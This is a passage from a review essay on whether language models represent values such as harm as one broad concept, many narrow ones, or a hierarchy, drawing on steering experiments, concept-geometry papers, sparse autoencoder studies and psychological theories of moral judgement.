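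The researchers also pushed the models from authority towards care and gave them a different questionnaire, based on Schwartz's theory of human values. In 76 percent of cases, the answers moved in the predicted direction, such as towards benevolence or away from tradition. On a question about political views, only 4 of the 14 models moved as predicted. The direction evidently affects answers to more than one questionnaire, but that also makes it look more like part of a general outlook than a narrow moral concept.

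The combination of ten latents that beat the foundation vector in 17 of 20 cases was the sum of their directions, each scaled to length one. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it had clear effects on authority and loyalty, on which the foundation vectors had little effect. But at full strength it also lowered the model's MMLU score by about 3.4 points, compared with at most 0.6 points for the foundation vector.

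This result gives the fragmented view less support than it seems to. The researchers chose the latents because they were close to the broad vector, and adding them up brings the total closer still. Suppose that each of k latents has a cosine of c with the broad vector v, and that what remains of each latent is at a right angle to v and to the remainders of the others. In the sum, the parts along v add up to kc. The remainders point in different directions, so together they have a length of only √(k(1 − c²)). The cosine between the sum and v is therefore

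kc / √(k²c² + k(1 − c²)) = c√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c²)

If ten latents each have a cosine of 0.3 with the broad vector, their sum has a cosine of about 0.7 with it. Real latents will overlap in messier ways, but the sum will tend to keep what they share and dilute what is specific to each. The experiment shows that a mixture of latents can steer better than a difference in means, but it doesn't isolate a single narrow feature. That would require steering with one latent alone, such as the bullying latent, and checking whether the model became stricter about bullying but not about neglect.

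### Narrow concepts that move together

A model could also have many narrow concepts that are hard to edit separately. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built directions for 32 pairs of opposites, such as good and bad, soft and hard, and beautiful and ugly. The first three components accounted for more than 45 percent of the variance in these directions in a small Llama model and more than 33 percent in a large one, compared with about 9 percent if the directions were all at right angles and equally long. The first component corresponded closely to good versus bad.

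The overlap also affected steering. Kozlowski and Boutyline pushed the activations for a word along one direction, then asked the model to rate the word on the other scales. Pushing "piano" toward "beautiful", for instance, should also make the model more likely to call a piano soft. Across all the pairs, this side effect grew with the cosine between the two directions. It was much weaker in the large model, but so was the effect on the intended scale.

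Kozlowski and Boutyline argue against treating features as independent. Strengthening "fair" might also shift "safe" or "wise", by an amount that depends on the angles between them. But the first three components, which the concepts share, left out over half of the variance in the small model and about two thirds in the large one, so they miss much of what distinguishes one concept from another.

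## The view that narrow concepts are nested inside broad ones

On the nested view, a model has a broad concept of harm as well as narrower ones such as violence and fraud, and each narrow concept combines the broad one with a part specific to it. This would explain why researchers find evidence both for one broad feature and for many narrow ones, since their choice of comparison group affects which part they detect. An engineer could then edit either the shared part or the part specific to one kind of harm.

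Ordinary categories are nested. A dog is a mammal and a mammal is an animal, so "animal" is a parent concept and "mammal" is its child. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) give the most precise account of how a model might represent such a hierarchy. They start from what steering with a concept should do, derive the geometry this requires, and test it on ordinary nouns and verbs.

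### Concepts without an opposite

The theory covers only the last step of a language model, where it assigns a probability to each possible next token. By then the model has turned the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x). It also has a fixed vector γ(y), called an unembedding, for every token y in its vocabulary. The probability of y depends on the dot product of the two:

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′))

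The sum runs over all tokens y′. Earlier work by three of the same researchers studied concepts that come in pairs. "Man" and "woman" differ in the same way as "king" and "queen", so the difference gives a direction from male to female. "Animal" has no such pairs, because there is no non-animal version of a dog.

Park and colleagues therefore define the direction by its effects. Adding it to λ(x) must make animal words more likely without affecting concepts that vary independently of being an animal, such as the language of the text. It must also not change the relative odds of different kinds of animal. If it made mammals more likely relative to birds, it would be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

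They also need a way to measure angles. One can stretch or skew the unembeddings and apply the opposite change to the context vectors without altering any probability, so the angles in the original coordinates are somewhat arbitrary. Park and colleagues choose coordinates in which independent concepts are at right angles, and call the dot product there the causal inner product. They estimate these coordinates by whitening:

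g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

This subtracts the average unembedding E[γ], then uses the covariance matrix to rescale the space so that the unembeddings vary equally in every direction.

Adding a vector v to the context now changes the log odds of token y₁ against token y₀ by v·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)). If v is the direction for "animal", the change must be zero between "cat" and "dog". The vectors g(y) for all animal words must therefore have the same dot product with v, and those for all other words must share a second value, which is zero with a suitable choice of origin. Park and colleagues expect real models to come close to this ideal without matching it.

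A direction has no length, so concepts represented only as directions can't be subtracted from one another. Park and colleagues therefore give each concept a vector, scaled so that its dot product with the vector of any word that belongs to the concept equals its own squared length. A category such as {mammal, bird, fish} then becomes a polytope, a shape with one concept at each corner. If the model can vary the concepts freely, three of them form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron.

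### What a child adds to its parent

Write p for the vector of a parent concept and c for the vector of its child. The main theorem is that the parent is at a right angle to the difference between the two:

p·(c − p) = 0

If p is the vector for "animal" and c is the vector for "mammal", adding c − p shifts the output from other animals towards mammals. By definition, adding p must not change how likely mammals are relative to other animals, so p and c − p are at a right angle in the causal inner product. By the same argument, the vector for "animal" is at a right angle to the difference between "bird" and "mammal". Further down the hierarchy, each step is at a right angle to the one before.

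A child's vector c is therefore its parent's vector p plus a perpendicular vector. By Pythagoras' theorem, |c|² = |p|² + |c − p|², so c is longer than p. The cosine between them is |p|/|c|, which is close to 1 when the added vector is short compared with p.

### Harm, violence and fraud

Suppose harm is the vector (2, 0, 0), violence is (2, 1, 0) and fraud is (2, 0, 1). The dot product of violence and fraud is 4 and each has length √5, so their cosine is 0.8. Subtracting harm from each leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are at right angles to harm and to each other. The theorem requires only the right angle with harm, so in a real model the two remainders could be at some other angle to each other.

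The effect of an edit also depends on where the words lie. For the three vectors to meet the definition exactly, "stab" has to be at (2, 1, −4), since this gives it a dot product of 4 with harm, 5 with violence and 0 with fraud. By the same reasoning, "embezzle" is at (2, −4, 1). "Pollute", a harm of neither kind, is at (2, −4, −4), and the harmless "walk" is at (0, 0, 0). Adding each vector once changes the log odds of each word, relative to "walk", as follows:

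| Vector added | "stab" | "embezzle" | "pollute" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm (2, 0, 0) | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Violence (2, 1, 0) | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Violence minus harm (0, 1, 0) | +1 | −4 | −4 |

Subtracting the harm vector makes all three harms less likely and keeps the odds between them the same. Subtracting the violence vector suppresses only violence, even though its cosine with the fraud vector is 0.8. Subtracting the difference vector makes "stab" slightly less likely and the other two harms much more likely, although this vector might look like the purest form of violence.

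If the words don't fit the definition, the violence vector can also affect fraud. Suppose "embezzle" were at (2, 0, 1), like the fraud vector. Adding the violence vector would then raise "embezzle" by 4, nearly as much as it raises "stab". An engineer therefore can't tell from the cosine between two concept vectors how much an edit to one will affect the other.

### The test on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested the theory with WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. They counted a word as a member of every group above it, so "dog" belongs to both "mammal" and "animal". They kept the groups with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, which left 593 noun and 364 verb concepts. They estimated each concept's vector by looking for a direction along which the concept's words lie close together and far from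 other words.

They first checked that such vectors exist by estimating each one from 70 percent of a concept's words. They then scored the held-out words, along with random words, on a scale where members of the concept should get 1 and other words 0. Most held-out members scored near 1 and random words near 0. When they shuffled the unembeddings among the words, held-out members scored near 0 too, so the result depends on what the words mean.

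They then calculated the effect of steering. Moving from "plant" to "animal" raised the log odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average, but changed the log odds between reptile and mammal words by only 0.06. Moving from "fluid" to "solid" shifted the log odds by 9.8 for the parent concepts and 0.4 for a pair of child concepts, "crystal" and "food". The effect varied more between individual words. The shifts for reptile and mammal words had a standard deviation of 1.2, enough to roughly triple the odds for some pairs or cut them to a third. These numbers are calculated directly from the unembeddings and are the same for any text, so they don't show how the earlier layers work.

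As the theorem predicts, the cosine between p and c − p was close to zero across nouns and verbs in Gemma and nouns in LLaMA-3-8B. Without whitening, the cosines in Gemma were not near zero. The studies of 55 harms and of moral foundations used ordinary dot products on activations from earlier layers, so even if the nested view is right, subtracting a harm vector from a violence vector in those activations might not separate them cleanly.

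### The same geometry in nonsense categories

Critics objected that this geometry appears almost everywhere, first in a post called *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* and then in a longer version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They ran Park and colleagues' code on two new sets of words. The first grouped emotion words under headings such as joy, sadness and anger. Joy words landed around zero on the sadness axis, although the critics expected opposites to have negative values. The second set had five lists of about a hundred unrelated things each, including one that began with toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus and submarine. These nonsense lists also produced right angles and polytopes, and so did animal words with random, untrained unembeddings.

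The critics' explanation starts with whitening, which can put every token at a right angle to every other if the model has at least as many dimensions as tokens. The theorem then holds for any hierarchy. Their example has six tokens, the letters a to f, where a, b and c are "bleggs" and a on its own is a "lant". If the six whitened tokens lie along six perpendicular axes, the blegg vector is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0) and the lant vector is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The difference is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0), and its dot product with the blegg vector is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so the two are exactly perpendicular, as the theorem predicts, even though the hierarchy is meaningless.

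Gemma has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so its tokens can't all be at right angles to one another. But random directions in a space that large are nearly at right angles, so even a made-up hierarchy would have nearly right angles. Polytopes are even easier to get. Nearly any set of concepts forms one, with a concept at each corner, because a random point in a space this large almost never falls inside the shape formed by a few others. One commenter repeated the test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary and also found polytopes, though their corners were closer to the centre than those for animals.

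Park replied that the plot of joy and sadness had never used a vector for joy. The cosine between joy and sadness, calculated from the critics' word lists, was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and the difference between the two vectors was 0.68. The small positive cosine fits the nested view, since joy and sadness are both emotions. The critics still worried about steering, because subtracting sadness from a model won't produce joy if the two vectors aren't opposites. An engineer trying to make a model kinder by subtracting cruelty could have the same problem.

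Park agreed that the first version of the paper lacked adequate baselines, and the researchers added several. One replaced each concept's real parent with a random one. If a parent vector p and a child vector c were unrelated, at a right angle and equal in length, the cosine between p and c − p would be about −0.7, because c − p contains −p. With random parents, the cosines were far from zero, so high dimensions alone don't explain the result.

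In the blegg example, however, the child's words are also among the parent's words. To check whether this overlap alone could produce near-zero cosines, the researchers shuffled the unembeddings so that each concept became a random set of words, while keeping the sets nested. The cosines were still close to zero, so the critics were right that overlap could produce the result. They then estimated each concept from a separate random 70 percent of its words, so that the child's sample was no longer entirely inside the parent's. The cosines for shuffled words fell to around −0.2, while those for real words stayed near zero, because a mammal word missing from the "animal" sample still resembles the animal words in it and a random word does not.

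The polytopes are weak evidence for the theory because nonsense produces them too. The right angle between a parent concept and what its child adds is better supported, but only because of the last baseline.

### How word statistics could produce the hierarchy

The right angles may come from how often words appear near each other, rather than from anything a model does with hierarchies in particular. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive a similar pattern from these frequencies. Their measure compares how often words i and j appear together, P_ij, with how often they would by chance, PᵢPⱼ, and is approximately log(P_ij / PᵢPⱼ) when the ratio is near one. On average, the measure falls as two words get further apart in WordNet, by about 70 percent per step in the paper's fitted curve.

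Word2vec, an older method, learns one vector per word from the words around it, so its vectors depend on these statistics. Nava and Wyart proved that in an idealised tree, the main components of such vectors separate broad branches first and finer ones later. For living things, one component separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Nava and Wyart found the same order in word2vec vectors for many parts of WordNet and in Gemma's unembeddings.

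They also repeated Park and colleagues' main test on vectors built only from the fitted curve. The cosines between p and c − p were again close to zero, though not exactly zero, even without noise. So the hierarchy in the vectors is real, but a model could have it without using "animal" as a unit in its reasoning. Likewise, violence and fraud might share a component because both words often appear in crime reports, whether or not the model has a concept of harm that covers both.

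### Hierarchies inside the model

Park and colleagues could study only single tokens at the last step. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied intermediate layers and names that span several tokens, such as Babe Ruth. They used four Llama and Qwen models and five domains: places, people, organisations, living things and research topics. For a prompt such as "Osaka is part of", they learned a linear map from the activation for Osaka to the one for Japan, with a separate map for each domain and level of the hierarchy. They then ran the maps backwards to get a direction for each parent. They tested these directions on branches not used in training, so maps learned on Europe, the Americas and Oceania had to work for Asia and Africa.

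In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the right parent in 52 percent of cases for research topics and up to 93 percent for organisations. Replacing one parent's direction with another's made the new parent more likely than the old one in 35 to 67 percent of cases, depending on the domain. For example, the edit made the model place the city of Silvassa in Japan instead of India, but it couldn't make the model classify LeBron James as a tennis player. The researchers kept only relations that the model already answered correctly, so these figures cover the easier cases.

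The directions worked best when the researchers limited the maps to about 150 to 250 dimensions, out of several thousand. Maps learned in one domain often identified parents in another, but edits based on them mostly failed there. Different domains seem to have similarly shaped hierarchies in different parts of the activation space. An engineer editing a hierarchy of harms would probably have to learn its directions from harms rather than from places or animals. These experiments support the nested view in the layers where an engineer would want to intervene, but they don't test the right angle that Park and colleagues predicted.

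### Why harm and unfairness may not form a tree

No one seems to have tested the theorem on moral concepts. Some of the WordNet concepts may be moral, but Park and colleagues don't report on them separately. Yu and colleagues split moral foundations into finer latents, which is a step towards identifying parent and child concepts. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) compares the directions of probes for six foundations and finds that they share a component but remain distinct. That fits the nested view, but a test of the theorem would need a vector for the parent concept as well as its children.

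Moral concepts also probably fit the theory less well than animals do. Under the definition, adding the harm vector has to raise "murder" and "litter" by the same amount, just as adding the animal vector has to raise "cat" and "dog" equally. A model that represents degrees of harm, as BERT's moral direction seemed to, can't meet that condition exactly. Context also affects whether a word describes harm more than it affects whether a word names an animal. For example, "cut" can describe what a surgeon does or what a mugger does.

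A bigger problem is that the theorem applies only when everything in the child concept also belongs to the parent. Harm and unfairness overlap, but neither contains the other. A deserved fine harms the person who pays it but isn't unfair. A teacher who gives one pupil an undeserved extra mark is unfair, perhaps without harming anyone. Unfair dismissal is both harmful and unfair, so it would have two parents.

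A concept can have two parents in this geometry, but the result of subtracting one of them is harder to interpret. Suppose that harm is (2, 0, 0), unfairness is (0, 2, 0), and their child, fraud, is (2, 2, 1). Subtracting harm from fraud leaves (0, 2, 1), which is at a right angle to harm, as the theorem requires. But unfairness accounts for four fifths of the remainder's squared length. An engineer who mistook the remainder for the part specific to fraud would mostly be editing unfairness, and could change how the model treats biased referees and rigged lotteries.

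The existing tests avoid this problem. When WordNet gave a concept several parents, Park and colleagues used only one of them. Nava and Wyart reduced WordNet to a tree and left out ambiguous words. Every item in Sakata and colleagues' data had a single parent.

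## The view that no level of detail is privileged

The unified, fragmented and nested views all assume that a model divides values up in some definite way. On a fourth view, much of the division comes from the tool used to find the features. A large sparse autoencoder divides harm more finely than a small one does, and neither division is wrong. If this view is right, there is no single answer to how many value features a model has.

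The main evidence comes from Leask and colleagues, who asked whether SAEs find what they call canonical units. A canonical set of features would be unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (no feature in it divides into smaller ones). They developed one technique to test completeness and another to test atomicity.

### Stitching dictionaries together

A latent that appears only in the larger of two SAEs could carry new information, or it could be a finer version of something the smaller SAE already has. Stitching tests this by inserting the latent into the smaller SAE and measuring the reconstruction error again. The error should fall if the latent carries new information and rise if it is a duplicate, because the SAE then adds the same thing twice. For example, if the smaller SAE already reconstructs the harm in a sentence as (3, 0, 0) and the new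 latent adds another (3, 0, 0), the result is twice as long as it should be.

There are too many combinations of latents to test them all, so Leask and colleagues sorted the latents by direction. A latent from the larger SAE, with direction dᵢ, counts as novel if

max over j of cos(dᵢ, eⱼ) < θ

where the eⱼ are the directions in the smaller SAE and θ is a threshold, set at 0.7 for GPT-2 Small. The others are reconstruction latents, which mostly cover what the smaller SAE already covers.

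In an earlier write-up, Bussmann and Leask gave the counts for the two smallest dictionaries, with 768 and 1,536 latents. Of the larger dictionary's 657 novel latents, 628 reduced the error when inserted one at a time, and inserting all 657 reduced it by almost 10 percent. One novel latent fired on "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller dictionary had a cosine of only 0.35. Of the 879 reconstruction latents, 598 increased the error and 281 reduced it, so the threshold sorts this group only roughly.

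Reconstruction latents can still replace the latents they resemble. Leask and colleagues linked latents across the two dictionaries wherever their cosine similarity was above the threshold, then swapped each linked group as a whole. The swaps almost always reduced the number of latents active at once. The researchers inserted the novel latents and then swapped the rest, moving gradually from 768 latents to 12,288, and no size along the way stood out as the natural one. Some latents in the larger SAE resembled several in the smaller one, so they seem to have combined existing concepts rather than split one. Two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, gave similar results, but only with a threshold of 0.4.

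The cosine is also only one way to compare latents. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can have the same direction but never fire on the same text, or have perpendicular directions but always fire together. For example, a latent for poisoned food and one for poisoned wells might share a direction, and stitching would treat them as duplicates. This probably made little difference in GPT-2, where Leask and colleagues found that, among pairs with cosines above 0.5, the cosine accounted for 87 percent of the variation in how similarly the latents fired.

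### A dictionary of dictionary entries

Stitching shows that small dictionaries are incomplete, which might just be a reason to train larger ones. But larger dictionaries may not be atomic. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE that rebuilds the directions of another SAE's latents instead of a model's activations. It approximates each direction dᵢ as a sum of a few meta-latents m₁, m₂ and so on:

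dᵢ ≈ sᵢ₁m₁ + sᵢ₂m₂ + …

where most of the strengths s are zero. They trained it on the GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents and gave it 2,304 meta-latents, of which about four were active for each latent.

One latent in the large dictionary fired on references to Albert Einstein, which seems like a very narrow concept. The meta-SAE broke it into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. It broke a latent for rugby into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R. To check whether these decompositions made sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

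But the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may also have a component that no other latent shares. How well latents decompose also depends on how the SAE was trained. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared standard SAEs with a design that trains several nested dictionaries together. For the largest dictionaries, meta-SAEs explained 55 percent of the variance in the standard latents and 42 percent in the nested ones. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) penalised an SAE during training whenever a meta-SAE could easily rebuild its latents.

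The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar one from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE worked almost as well. The entries of a small dictionary can therefore serve as parts for the entries of a large one, but stitching showed that the small dictionary leaves things out. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a unique and complete set of atomic features, though they are unsure whether such a set exists.

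### One model, different numbers of harms

If a larger dictionary splits one latent for harm into a dozen, the model has not changed. The number of harm features a researcher reports therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary she trained.

*ELROND* (2026) trained SAEs of six sizes on the same 50,000 data points from an image-generating model, all for the concept "Monster", and allowed 32 active latents per input. In the smallest dictionary, 1,497 of the 2,048 entries were active at least once, compared with 9,228 of the 65,536 in the largest. The number of latents for "Monster" rose only about sixfold while the dictionary grew 32-fold, so most of the extra entries went unused. Even so, each dictionary would give a different count of "Monster" features.

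Dictionary size can also affect conclusions about safety. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) examined which latents changed when a Gemma model was fine-tuned to use software tools. At one layer, the study classed 42.5 percent of the changed latents as collateral with a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, 26 percent with 65,000 and 12 percent with 262,000. It suggests that small dictionaries bundle unrelated concepts together. The training would seem to have disturbed far more of the model to someone who used only the smallest dictionary than to someone who used the largest.

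Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task. In their tests, the best size for detecting a property such as a review's sentiment with a single latent varied between datasets. Larger dictionaries generally did worse when they switched off latents to remove one concept without affecting others. *SAEBench* (2025) compared many SAE designs. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better and had latents that were easier to describe, but in most designs they were worse at removing an unwanted cue from a classifier. An engineer looking for harmful text could try several sizes, because she can check the results against labelled examples. The advice is less helpful for choosing a goal to install, since there is no agreed test of whether she has picked the right one.

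### Is the tool at fault?

Defenders of a natural level can reply that SAEs may miss a level that exists. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, gives a good reason to distrust SAEs here. He derives conditions that an optimal dictionary must meet, including that no latent is active only when another is. On the nested view, "poisoning" is active only when "harm" is, so an optimal dictionary couldn't contain latents for both, even if the model represents both. An SAE's failure to show a hierarchy may therefore not be evidence that the model lacks one.

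SAEs also learn different features when only the random starting point of training differs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier work in which about 70 percent of features differed between such runs, and traces part of the problem to a single dominant direction in the activations. Removing that direction raised the share of the 50 most important features that appeared in both runs to between 73 and 99.5 percent, depending on the model. Less important features still matched less often. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), separate runs on trained models shared many latents, but most of this agreement disappeared on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable latents must therefore reflect something about the trained model, not just the SAE method.

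Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the strongest case for a natural level in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model builds each representation by adding up a few features from a fixed list. They prove that if the features appear in enough combinations and strengths, no other list of the same length, with the same limit on how many features are active at once, can rebuild every representation exactly. A shorter list would sometimes need at least twice as many active features. This also answers the "blue square" example, because one latent can replace both features only if their strengths stay in proportion. If a model represents how harmful and how deceptive an act is, and the two vary independently, a single "harmful deception" latent can't rebuild both.

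The theory explains why dictionaries of different sizes learn different latents. In a simple example, harm is the vector (2, 0, 0), violence adds (0, 1, 0) and fraud adds (0, 0, 1). A dictionary with one latent will learn a direction close to harm. With two latents, it does best by learning (2, 1, 0) for violent harm and (2, 0, 1) for fraudulent harm, so neither latent fires on both. With three, it can learn harm, violence and fraud separately. The broad latent should therefore disappear at medium sizes and return at large ones.

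Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents and, among other things, looked for a latent that fires on words starting with "a". For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the percentage of words that the best such latent detected.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
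| 512 | 100 | 96 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | 100 | 24 | 34 | 39 |
| 131,072 | 100 | 95 | 93 | 98 |

When the smaller SAEs could use as many latents per text as the largest one, the broad latent no longer disappeared, so the limit on active latents had probably caused its disappearance. About 70 percent of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents also persisted, matching a direction in every larger dictionary with a cosine of at least 0.7. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59 percent of directions matched, compared with at most 15 percent for principal components.

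This is good evidence that dictionary size doesn't determine everything, but it doesn't show that the model has atoms. Peng and colleagues treated the latents of their largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms, and a larger dictionary might divide those too. Even Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had a cluster of latents for San Francisco. Peng and colleagues predict that this is because its sparsity penalty was too strong, but they haven't tested that. They also haven't tested moral concepts or models that generate text.

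Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, compared the 26 letters with the latents of 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. The latent that best covered words starting with a given letter matched that concept in only 5 percent of cases. Most were broader, and the one for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". A latent labelled "harm" could similarly stand for a neighbouring concept that has no ordinary name.

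### Telling a bad tool from a missing level

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values do nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests, so more SAE scores won't settle whether any level of detail is privileged. It would help more to test SAEs on artificial data in which the researcher already knows the concepts, because any mistake about those concepts must come from the SAE. Zhang and colleagues did this with clusters of points that had no parent and child concepts, and the SAEs' latents still formed a hierarchy. An apparent hierarchy of harms could also come from the SAE.

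A commenter on Bussmann and Leask's write-up suggested checking how often the latents that replace a broad one fire together. If the latents for poisoning, theft and unfair dismissal rarely fire on the same text, they are probably separate kinds of harm. If they usually fire in combination, they may be more like red, green and blue, which together define a space of colours. Then the number of latents would depend on how one divided the space.

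Interventions could provide the most direct evidence, because they test what the model uses. An engineer could edit SAE latents from dictionaries of several sizes, along with directions from probes and differences in means, and predict which answers would change. If the model represents harm as one concept, the broad edit should change its answers about poisoning, theft and unfair dismissal together, and narrow edits should rarely change one without the others. If it represents the narrow concepts separately, she should be able to change one at a time. To show that one level is privileged, she would have to find that it gives the best predictions whichever tool found the direction and whichever behaviour she tested. If the best level kept changing with the task, even with good tools, the view that no level is privileged would be right about the model as well as about SAEs.

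The steering experiments so far don't distinguish between these outcomes. The ten latents that Yu and colleagues combined were too close to the broad vector to count as a separate test. The side effects that Kozlowski and Boutyline found would appear whether concepts had no sharp boundaries or were separate but had overlapping directions.

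## What theories of human moral judgement predict

Psychologists disagree about whether people judge right and wrong by one principle, as monists hold, or by several, as pluralists hold. Researchers who study values in language models often take these theories as a guide, because models learn about morality from what people write. Some also use models as evidence about people. Yu and colleagues argue that the separate moral directions they found in models support pluralism about human judgement.

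### Harm as the common element

The main monist theory is dyadic morality, named after the pair of an agent and a victim. In *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) argued that people understand every moral wrong as someone intentionally making someone else suffer, even when the act seems to hurt nobody. Schein and Gray (2018) revised the theory in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* and admitted that the earlier claims had gone further than the evidence. In the revised version, people condemn an act when it breaks a norm, provokes a bad feeling and seems harmful. A man who spits in his own soup before eating it breaks a norm and disgusts the other diners, but he has no victim, so the theory predicts that they won't judge his act morally wrong.

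Harm here means whatever people perceive as harm, and the victim can be an animal, a nation or a soul. Schein and Gray begin with the sentence "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." "Gish" isn't a word, but readers still think the man did something wrong, apparently because an agent acted on someone vulnerable and she suffered.

The best-known evidence against the theory comes from "harmless wrongs". The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues told people about a brother and sister who have consensual sex in secret, and assured them that nobody was harmed. People condemned it anyway but struggled to say why. Schein and Gray reply that people never believed the assurance. In a 1993 study of adults in Philadelphia and rural Brazil, 64 percent thought such an act deserved punishment and 59 percent identified a victim. Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment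 in 2015 and found that participants did not believe the siblings' act would have no bad consequences.

Haidt's side could answer that people invent the harm to justify a verdict they have already reached. Gray, Schein and Ward tested this in 2014 by asking people to rate plainly harmful acts such as murder, harmless acts such as taking the bus, and supposedly harmless wrongs such as defiling a Bible. Half the participants had to answer quickly, while the rest had plenty of time. The hurried group perceived more harm, which is hard to explain if people only reason their way to the harm later.

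Schein and Gray also report that the more harm people perceived in "purity" violations, such as selling one's soul, the more strongly they condemned them (r = 0.70). Perceived harm therefore accounted for about half of the variation in condemnation (r² = 0.49). Some of the rest is noise in the ratings, but that still leaves room for other concerns. The correlation also doesn't show which comes first, and Schein and Gray think that judging an act wrong also makes people see harm in it. Historical cases are a little more helpful for working out the order. *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* gives the example of smoking, which people long regarded as a personal choice and began to condemn once they learned that second-hand smoke harms children.

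### Five foundations, six foundations or seven kinds of cooperation

Moral foundations theory is the main pluralist alternative. Its founders proposed that people are born prepared to moralise several kinds of concern, which each culture then develops in its own way. In 2013, Graham and colleagues set out five criteria for a foundation. The concern must be common in people's judgements of others, trigger automatic feelings, appear widely across cultures, show signs of being innate and fit an existing evolutionary explanation. They grouped care and fairness as concerns about individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as concerns that bind groups, but never insisted that there were exactly five foundations.

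In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) split fairness into equality and proportionality. If two people do unequal amounts of work, equality favours paying them the same and proportionality favours paying the harder worker more. A person can care about both or neither, so the two are not opposite ends of one scale. Their new questionnaire, developed with data from 25 populations, therefore measures six foundations.

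Morality as cooperation, a theory that Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues tested in 2019, starts from the problems people face when they live together. It has seven domains: helping family, loyalty to one's group, returning favours, bravery, deference to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property. According to *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021), Curry's group objects that moral foundations theory omits heroism, combines domains that should be separate, and wrongly counts purity and care as moral. An engineer who used morality as cooperation to list a model's values would look for bravery and respect for property, but might not look for care.

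### What questionnaires can measure

Most of the evidence for the foundations comes from questionnaires. The original questionnaire has 30 items, half asking how relevant something is to a moral decision ("Whether or not someone was cruel") and half asking for agreement with a statement. Researchers use factor analysis to find groups of items that people tend to answer alike. They then check how well a proposed grouping explains the answers, often with the comparative fit index (CFI), which compares the grouping with a baseline in which all items are unrelated. The CFI reaches 1 for a perfect fit, and researchers usually want at least 0.95.

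Five correlated factors fitted best in the first large sample, of 34,476 people, but the comparative fit index (CFI) was only 0.824. Later results varied widely. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory* used a short form of the questionnaire in 30 societies and reported a CFI of 0.94 in both the Western and the non-Western samples. The CFI was 0.681 among South Korean students who took the full questionnaire. One British study found that three factors fitted better than five. Zakharin and Bates (2024) at first listed this result wrongly and corrected it in *Correction*.

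Zakharin and Bates built a model that did fit, and replicated it in four other samples, with 11,496 people in total. It kept care and fairness, but split loyalty into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country, and separated purity from sanctity. With hierarchy, that makes seven foundations. They also needed broader factors above these, including one that affected answers to all the items.

A monist might interpret this general factor as the common element in morality, but it could equally come from acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever a questionnaire states. The narrower factors are ambiguous too, because factor analysis describes how people differ, not how any one person reaches a verdict. Suppose everyone judges by harm alone, but only some people believe in souls. The believers will see harm in most of the purity items and the others will see it in few, so the purity items will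 form their own factor.

### Overlapping activity in the brain

Brain imaging gives more direct evidence of how people judge. *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology* (Hopp, Amir and colleagues, 2023) reports brain scans of 64 people as they judged short scenarios. Violations of the moral foundations activated areas used to think about other minds more than breaches of convention did. This fits dyadic morality, in which moral judgement depends on perceiving an agent and a victim. But a machine-learning classifier could also identify which foundation a person was judging from the pattern of brain activity. Hopp told UC Santa Barbara that monism and pluralism are "not necessarily mutually exclusive".

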